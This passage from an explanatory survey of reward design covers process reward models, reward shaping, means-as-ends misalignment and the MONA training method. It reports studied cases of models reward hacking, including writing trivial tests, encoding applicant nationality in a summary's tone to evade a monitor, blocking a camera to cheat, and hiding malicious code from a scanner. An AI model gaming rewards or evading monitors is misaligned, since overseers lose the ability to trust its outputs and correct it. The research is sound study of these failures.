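With these remedies, the PRM had a modest advantage over rewarding right answers alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the change in MATH accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.42 percentage points to a gain of 0.86. The remedies clearly prevented the damage from raw step scores, but these results are weak evidence that a PRM is worth the extra effort.

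### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (2025) transforms the scores so that the return from any step is the lowest score from that step to the end, instead of the sum. In the example, this return is 0.6 with or without the filler. An extra step can never raise the minimum, and the return stays within the range of a single score however long the solution is.

The paper compares the two rules on a real training example. With the sum, the model became more likely to write "thinking" steps, which had high scores, and learned to write only those, never solving the problem. With the minimum, every step in the example became less likely, and the probability of the first incorrect step fell the most.

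The minimum suits scores for correctness, since one wrong step invalidates a proof, but it suits values less well. If a model begins a hard problem with a sound step that leaves its chance of success at 0.2, then finds the key idea and solves it, the minimum is 0.2, and the first step gets a low return because the problem was hard.

### Progress measured by another model

The difference between two scores rewards progress without this penalty for difficulty. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step score should measure this difference. They report that PRMs with automatic labels had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%.

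Setlur and colleagues begin their argument with beam search, in which a program keeps the few most promising partial solutions and extends each. Suppose the latest step lowers one partial solution's value from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. A program that ranks them by value keeps the first, although its latest step was a mistake. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank partial solutions by value plus a weighted advantage, which also credits the second solution for its good step.

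In training, it matters whose chance of success the score measures. Suppose a designer uses the advantage A of the model in training and adds it, with weight α, to the action value Q that the update already uses. Then:

Q + αA = Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

V is the same for every step the model could write next, so subtracting it does not change the average update. The factor 1 + α only makes the update larger. The step scores therefore add no information beyond the outcome reward, though they may reduce noise.

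Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress with a different model or procedure, which they call the prover. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails is useless, because its chance of success is about the same after a good step as after a bad one.

One way to make a prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the progress is about twice as large as with a single attempt. With K = 50, the chance rises only from 0.995 to almost 1, so the progress is close to zero.

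Setlur and colleagues found that provers could improve a stronger model, provided that they distinguished its good steps from its bad ones and their assessments of those steps broadly matched the model's own.

Their method credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps. If it added up all the prover's progress from a step to the end, the total would be the outcome minus the prover's chance of success before that step. That chance doesn't depend on what the model writes next, so the prover would again add nothing new. Because the method leaves out later progress, the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same, and rewarding a step that helps only the prover can mislead the model.

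On Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished answers. Reinforcement learning with the scores was over 6% more accurate than with an outcome reward model alone, and needed a fifth to a sixth of the samples to reach the same accuracy.

### Progress with a charge for length

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate the chance of success during training by sampling completions from the model itself, instead of using a trained PRM. *Attention as a Compass* (2025), which takes this approach, explains that it avoids the work of training a PRM alongside the model and gives the model less opportunity to exploit one.

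Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, add a charge for length. Their program divides a solution into about eight segments, cutting at points where the model was unsure which token to write next. At each cut it makes the model answer within 16 tokens, several times over, and takes the share of right answers as the potential Φ. The advantage of segment k is:

Aₖ = R + α[γₖΦ(after) − Φ(before)]

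R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. The factor γₖ falls from 1 towards a floor of 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long filler segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 therefore changes the part in brackets by 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. At a potential of 0.1, the same filler changes it by only −0.01. This lets the model explore with little penalty while it is stuck, but penalizes rambling more once it nearly has the answer.

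Because γₖ depends on length, the shaping theorem does not apply. SHAPE gives up the theorem's guarantee in order to favour shorter solutions. It instead proves the weaker guarantee that any right solution earns more than any wrong one if α is below 0.5.

The table compares SHAPE with GRPO, a common method that rewards only the final answer, and with MRT, a 2025 method that also uses sampled completions. It shows each method's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems and average number of tokens per solution.

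| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

The penalty has to be moderate. When the floor was 0.7 instead of 0.9, the first model used about a quarter fewer tokens, but Ai and colleagues report that its performance collapsed. They think it cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty. With the same factor of 0.9 for every segment, regardless of length, solutions became 13% longer on one test and 22% longer on another.

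MRT's bonus for progress never adds up raw scores, but it can still reward the wrong behavior. The bonus for a segment is proportional to R − Φ(before), so a segment that starts from a poor position earns more if the answer turns out right. A model could therefore earn a larger bonus by worsening its position and then recovering. During training with MRT, the share of segments that lowered the chance of success sometimes jumped, while with SHAPE it declined steadily. This is consistent with the model worsening its position to earn the bonus, but does not show that it did.

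### Rewarding only the final answer

GRPO needs neither step scores nor a separate value model. It samples a group of answers to the same problem, rewards each one for being right, and subtracts the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so every token in a right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.)

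The group average estimates the model's chance of success at the start. In the earlier example this was 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.6, which equals the sum of the three steps' progress. GRPO gives each step 0.6 instead of 0.2. It also gives 0.6 to filler in a right answer, but adding filler does not increase the answer's reward.

A simple program can check answers in maths and code, so the model has no learned scorer to exploit. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives this and lower training costs as reasons why DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for its R1 model. Yang and colleagues find that methods of this kind, which use no learned value model and base credit on the complete return, dominate current practice.

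Step scores are meant to fix weaknesses in this method. If all the answers in a group are wrong, each has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Answers that are right by luck reinforce faulty reasoning. Ai and colleagues found that the GRPO-trained model often reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens on hard problems, apparently repeating itself, and that SHAPE largely removed these cases.

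### When each choice has done better

A developer who wants to know where a solution first goes wrong needs step scores. Zhang and colleagues applied an outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters to each partial solution, and its F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for their PRM of the same size. However, o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when they asked it to check the steps, so a specialised PRM may not be the best checker if cost is no concern.

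The choice between a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model matters less for picking the best of several finished answers. Their large PRM picked a right answer 69.3% of the time, and the outcome reward model 68.9%. In a wider survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that PRMs are often more effective for selection and search when a problem takes many steps and reliable step scores are available.

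PRMs do not show the same clear advantage in reinforcement learning as in answer selection, and rewards for the final answer can do better. Selection uses a PRM's scores to choose from a limited set of answers, whereas training keeps pushing the model towards whatever the PRM overrates. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step feedback can lead to long, unnecessary reasoning unless the designer also limits the solution as a whole.

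Step scores have helped in training when they measured progress and were used alongside the reward for the right answer, as in SHAPE and the work with provers. These comparisons used models with at most 27 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. Ai and colleagues note that progress is much harder to measure in tasks such as creative writing, where quality is subjective.

Another option is to use the step scores to choose training examples rather than as part of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) filters a model's sampled answers by how well the step scores agree with the final result. Averaging an answer's step scores worked better than taking their minimum (50.9% accuracy) or their sum (50.6%). According to the paper, the sum favours long answers, while a single misjudged step can decide the minimum.

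## Maximising a judgement of value over one step or many

An overseer who scores a step can include a forecast of where the step will lead, as trainers often do when they praise a move. A learner can take the action with the highest score at each step, or it can maximise the sum of all the scores it expects from now on. Maximising the sum may count the same future success many times, since several scores can forecast it. Maximising only the current score avoids this, but the learner then looks only as far ahead as the overseer does.

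### When a means counts as an end

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

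The true reward r should express only the terminal goals, while an instrumental goal can have a low reward and a high value V*. Marklund and colleagues study learned rewards that mix the two:

learned reward = (1 − β)r + βV*

The weight β ranges from 0, which gives only the true reward, to 1, which gives only the value. Behaviour is scored by its average true reward per step in a task that never ends, so adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour scores best.

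The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can choose to move or stay. In the common state, an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent waits there for 1/ε steps on average. From the instrumental goal, a move takes it straight to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it always goes back to the common state.

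Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves takes 17 steps per lap on average, 15 in the common state and one at each goal. Each lap earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

An agent at the instrumental goal earns 19 over the next two steps and is then back in the common state. Two average steps earn about 2.2, so being at the instrumental goal is worth about 16.8 more than being in the common state. The same calculation over one step shows that being at the terminal goal is worth 20 − 1.12, or about 18.9, more than being in the common state.

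| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward with β = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.86 |

The learned reward for the terminal goal is still about 15 times as large as the one for the instrumental goal. But a full lap now earns 1.31 + 19.86 in 17 steps, or about 1.25 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true reward.

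The small weight on value has a large effect because the agent can collect the 1.31 at every step but the 19.86 only once per lap. A longer wait in the common state makes this worse. The table applies Marklund and colleagues' formulas to other waits and prizes to show how much weight on value is enough to make the agent stay.

| Average wait in the common state | M | Best true reward per step | Weight on value above which the agent stays |
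|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 20 | 1.12 | 12.6% |
| 100 steps | 20 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 9.79 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

They prove that, for any weight above zero, the agent ends up at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward would again be safe, because the agent would receive −1 − 1.12 = −2.12 for each step it stayed at the instrumental goal and 0 on average for moving.

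### Where the mistake is likely to matter

A task is sensitive to this mistake when it has both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value, low-reward states that it can visit as often as it likes.

Marklund and colleagues find both in a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for the top rung indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and its rewards. In Private Eye, the program walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

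They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward includes credit for each short success, the AI therapist can earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would then stop coming. In another example, a person wants an agent to shut itself down, but an agent that earns reward for steps towards shutting down has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

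Preference learning can produce this mixture without anyone intending it. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and take into account the value of the state each move leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the program assumes people compare only immediate rewards, then with unlimited data it learns V* plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08. When people compare longer segments, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

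These proofs about the agent's behaviour cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues do not expect real learned rewards to be exact mixtures of r and V*, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The Atari programs are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, although other kinds of error also affected them. In Private Eye, for instance, the program sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that its reward also overrated near misses.

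### Acting on approval one step at a time

The same learned rewards cause no trouble for an agent that looks only at the reward of the next state. At the instrumental goal, it compares a reward of 1.31 for staying with 19.86 for moving, so it moves. In the common state, moving gives it a chance of getting a reward of 1.31 and staying gives it 0, so it also moves. Even pure value works as the reward for this agent, because 18.9 is more than 16.8.

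Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building agents this way in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, begins with the worry that if machines as intelligent as people pursue their own goals, those goals may shape the future as much as ours do. An approval-directed agent needs no description of a good future to aim for. If it should book a train early because fares will rise, the overseer has to know that fares will rise and rate early booking highly.

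One objection is that the agent may learn to do things that only look good. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* replies that overseers would also train the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as they want, thoroughly check a random sample of these explanations, and punish any that seemed subversive. This helps only if overseers can recognise a bad explanation, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable than they are.

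### MONA's training rule

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to choose:

a = argmax over a of [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

Here r_I is the ordinary immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The formula leaves out the rewards of later steps, so the discount factor is 0, as in TAMER. To train the agent with this formula, the researchers let it complete an episode, split the episode into single steps, and run a standard policy-gradient update on each step as if it were a separate episode. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

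MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, the agent might disable a sensor in one step so that it can cheat in a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the early step because of the reward that follows it. MONA gives the early step no credit for that reward, even if nobody notices the cheating.

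The agent can do better than the overseer would. Suppose the overseer of the three-state corridor can only imagine choosing each move by coin toss, and bases its approval on the values of that policy. At B, approval is 0.9 × 7.36 ≈ 6.6 for moving right and 0.9 × 4.29 ≈ 3.9 for moving left, so the agent moves right. By the same calculation it also moves right at A and C, which is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval comes from the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval comes from the best policy's values, the agent behaves optimally.

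### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that they designed to encourage multi-step hacks. Both methods used the same supervision but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs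 of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to show much improvement. They think this instruction affected what it learned.

In the second environment, the model first summarises a loan application. The summary should leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application from that summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct answer agrees with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with their nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

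The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. Swapping only the nationalities sharply lowered its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide nationality. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it in the tone of the summary.

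The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for training with PPO:

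| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA can remove a hack that an agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. Under MONA, an agent that cheated every time at the start of training stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

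Another environment gave no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so they ended up bidding the same way under both methods.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method stops an agent from learning good strategies that people cannot understand, as well as harmful ones.

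Approval does not have to be perfect. In the programming environment, the scores for the tests ignored coverage, yet the model became a better programmer. In Camera Dropbox, adding random noise to the approval made agents that looked one step ahead less reliable at the task, but agents with a somewhat longer horizon could do it well without cheating.

The right horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes, which a designer usually doesn't know. In a version of the grid where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it began to cheat only at a longer horizon.

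The results for longer horizons also involve some double counting. The paper's general formula adds approval once, after the last step the agent considers. For the grid, the paper describes adding approval to the reward at every step, so an agent with a long horizon sums many forecasts of the same future. The incentive to cheat does not depend on this, since two boxes earn more than one even without approval.

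Because MONA would probably reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Using the monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training can teach an agent to evade the monitor. For example, an agent that sends malicious code may learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it.

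### How much can fit into one step

MONA cannot prevent a hack that needs only one step. In the programming environment, the model could have read the expected answers in its own tests and written a program that returned them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering its user in a single reply. An agent whose single step is to write and run a long program could carry out an entire harmful plan before anyone scored the step.

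A designer therefore has to choose steps that are short enough for the overseer to judge and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a weak agent can take fairly long steps, but they warn that a far more capable one may be safe only with very short steps, and they do not know how short. The overseer also has to score more steps when each one is shorter.

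Even with suitable steps, MONA removes only one cause of hacking. An agent may still happen to take the first half of a hack because that step looks good by itself, or it may have learned long-term aims from earlier training. A longer horizon also does not always give a higher return. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

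### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection also depends on what the approval is based on. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out and scores it by the result, training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again, because the later reward reaches the earlier action through the overseer's score.

Farquhar and colleagues showed a less obvious version of this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that they did not train, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the other copy's decision. Optimising only one step ahead did not prevent this, since each score already included the reward for the completed hack.

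They think the safest overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This rules out many useful actions, because recognising a good plan is often easier than carrying it out. They therefore expect that overseers should usually predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent does next. Their main comparisons used approval based on these predictions.

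Consulting a better forecaster can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer of the loan model sets up a prediction market, where traders bet on the reward each summary will lead to. The traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why, so the overseer approves of the hack without understanding it.

In most applications the overseer would be a trained model. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

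That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that has learned so little may be unable to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the approval was safe. Heath's classifiers also had to learn from examples of cheating. A designer can provide those for a known trick in a small grid, but not for the undetected hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

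## Checking a written reward and allowing for its errors

A designer who writes a reward function for an ordinary learner has to check what the rewards add up to over a whole run, unlike the overseer of a myopic learner. The designer can find many faults this way before training begins.

### Six checks in the corridor

Suppose the designer of the three-state corridor adds a milestone reward of 2 for every step from B to C, on top of the 10 for entering G. The learner starts at B, and the objective is still to reach G quickly. The table lists six checks of this reward, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

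| Check | What it detects | Result for the milestone reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a few whole trajectories by hand and compare their returns | A preference for worse behaviour | Without discounting, going straight to G earns 12, and stepping back once on the way earns 14 |
| Search for loops with a net gain | Reward that the learner can collect forever | Each trip from B to C and back gains 2 |
| Inspect every ending | Reasons to avoid finishing or to quit early | Entering G pays 10 but stops the milestone rewards |
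| Add a small constant to every step | Dependence on an arbitrary zero point | At γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 makes shuttling forever (11.5) better than finishing (11.2) |
| Vary γ | Behaviour that is right for only some discount factors | Finishing wins at γ = 0.9 (11 against 10.5), and shuttling wins at γ = 0.99 (100.5 against 11.9) |
| Plot the task objective beside the training reward | Faults that the other checks missed | At γ = 0.99, the reward rises while fewer episodes reach G |

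Ranking the trajectories without discounting is useful even if the learner will discount, because discounting can hide a fault in the reward. With γ = 0.9, going straight to G has a return of 11 and stepping back once has a return of 10.9, so the order looks right despite the fault. A wrong order proves that something is wrong with the reward, but a right order doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because the designer may not have thought of the trajectory that exploits a fault.

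The designer can use a standard graph algorithm to check whether a small environment without random effects has any cycle with positive total reward. In a large environment, the designer can only test the loops that come to mind, such as undoing a step and repeating it.

The endings to inspect include failures and time limits. Suppose every move in the corridor gives a reward of −6, and a door to the left of A also ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and no milestone, walking from A to the goal gives a return of −8.16, while leaving by the door gives −6, so a learner that maximizes return will leave by the door.

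In a task that ends, adding a large enough constant to the reward nearly always changes the best behaviour, so the useful number is the smallest constant that does. At γ = 0.9, that constant is about 1.1 for the original corridor, but the milestone lowers it to about 0.06. A reward learned from comparisons needs an especially wide margin, because the comparisons may not determine the constant.

The discount factor deserves the same attention as the reward. The milestone does no harm until γ reaches about 0.905, so a designer who tested it at 0.9 and later raised γ past that point would make the milestone harmful without changing the reward. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting as a source of misalignment alongside shaping and trial-and-error design.

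If the plot shows a high reward and poor behaviour, the designer can write out a good trajectory by hand and calculate its return. If the good trajectory earns less than the learned behaviour, the reward is wrong, and if it earns more, the learner has not found the good trajectory yet.

### An audit of driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks of this kind and applies them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Most of the papers came from leading robotics and machine learning venues. Knox and colleagues studied ten of them in detail, and for nine of those they had to ask the authors for basic facts such as the discount factor or when an episode ended.

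| What they looked for | Papers they could assess | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping rewards mixed into the reward | 19 | 13, and arguably 2 more |
| A higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked | 9 | 7 |
| Tolerance of more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has | 9 | 9 |
| A reward tuned by trial and error | 8 | 8 |
| An incomplete description of the task | 10 | 9 |

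The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, keep the steering wheel straight or avoid changing lanes. These are opinions about how to drive well, and each can be wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight detailed papers that used shaping separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a reason to think it was safe. One of them reported that its car failed to take the best line because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

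Comparing crashing with staying parked requires only two returns. A reward can wrongly rank crashing higher if the points for driving half the journey outweigh the crash penalty. Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers they reviewed used discounting in training.

The two rewards that passed this test failed a stricter one. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and crashing halfway has −50. Staying parked is exactly as good as a gamble that succeeds with probability p when:

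0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful drives for every crash. If the journey is 10 kilometres long, the car covers 55 kilometres per crash, counting the half-finished journey. Any driver who does better than this receives a higher reward on average than a parked car.

Knox and colleagues compared such figures with estimates for people. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but its error is smaller than a factor of 2,000. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

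Knox and colleagues argue against using a small crash penalty to keep a beginner from learning never to move. They reason that the right penalty for this purpose would have to grow as the learner improved, whereas the definition of the task should stay the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty in the task and temporarily reducing it through shaping.

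They treat some of their other findings as warnings rather than proof of a fault. A reward that leaves out passenger comfort does not penalise violent braking. One that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts some of the damage twice.

Checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour becomes harder as tasks grow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) judged such checks impractical for driving in traffic, but found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards and called for an automatic method.

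### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Designers often skip such checks and tune a reward by training a learner, watching it and adjusting the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They also tested what can go wrong in a small grid called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The learner is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its task score is the number of steps it is not hungry.

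A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by task score over all of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. If the quality of a reward did not depend on the learner, the rank correlation would be close to 1. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 rewards written by people, changing the algorithm gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

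With one reward, the agent was well fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 of 400,000 steps at γ = 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The scores cover all of training, so they are also lower for rewards that lead to the right behaviour slowly. The rankings therefore show that a reward suits some learners better than others, but they don't show that the optimal behaviour under that reward has changed.

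Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 participants whose rewards they could assess for overfitting, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose definition of overfitting, because the final choice might still have done better with the other two.

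A more serious problem was that 53% of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best behaviour was wrong in some layout of the grid. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and being hungry was better than being thirsty. The resulting reward was:

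| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number seems reasonable by itself, but together they can make drinking forever and never eating the best behaviour under this reward. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart. A learner at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10. It then walks nine steps to the water at −1 per step and nine steps back at 0.3 per step. Even if it doesn't get thirsty again on the way back, it earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.3 on every step when it isn't thirsty.

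Most participants (83%) reasoned this way about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the rewards would add up. Even designers who know how the learner works can therefore give judgements of individual states to a program that sums them, the same mistake people make when they praise a virtual dog. However, the study covered only one small task, and in many real tasks the designer has no agreed score to test a reward against.

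Knox and colleagues accept tuning a reward by trial and error when it is a shaping bonus kept separate from the true reward, or when watching a learner changes the designer's mind about what the task should be. In other cases, a designer who has tuned a reward with one learner should test it with another algorithm, another γ and a harder layout before relying on it.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

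Comparing trajectories by hand becomes more useful if it produces a score, because the designer can then see whether a change has helped. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by expected return. The coefficient compares the two rankings:

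coefficient = (P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed.

In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking of the four options agrees with the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

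The score counts all disagreements equally, so the 0.67 in this example could come from a reward that penalises crashes dangerously little or from a trivial disagreement over which of two bad drives is worse. A score of 1 does not guarantee agreement on trajectories outside the sample. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend sampling very different behaviours, for example from learners partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

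Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards on behalf of a domain expert, whose ranking of 12 trajectories they could see. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better learners in 65% of their choices. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task score, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make.

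In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to practice, in which 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the returns. Learners trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group's. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the size of the gain is very uncertain with so few participants.

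Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. For each comparison, the loss is:

loss = 1 − y tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)]

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference between the returns. The loss is at most 2, which limits the effect of one mistaken answer. The usual logistic loss keeps growing as the model assigns more probability to the opposite answer. In three standard simulated tasks, the new loss did at least as well as the logistic loss.

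### Measuring the distance between two rewards

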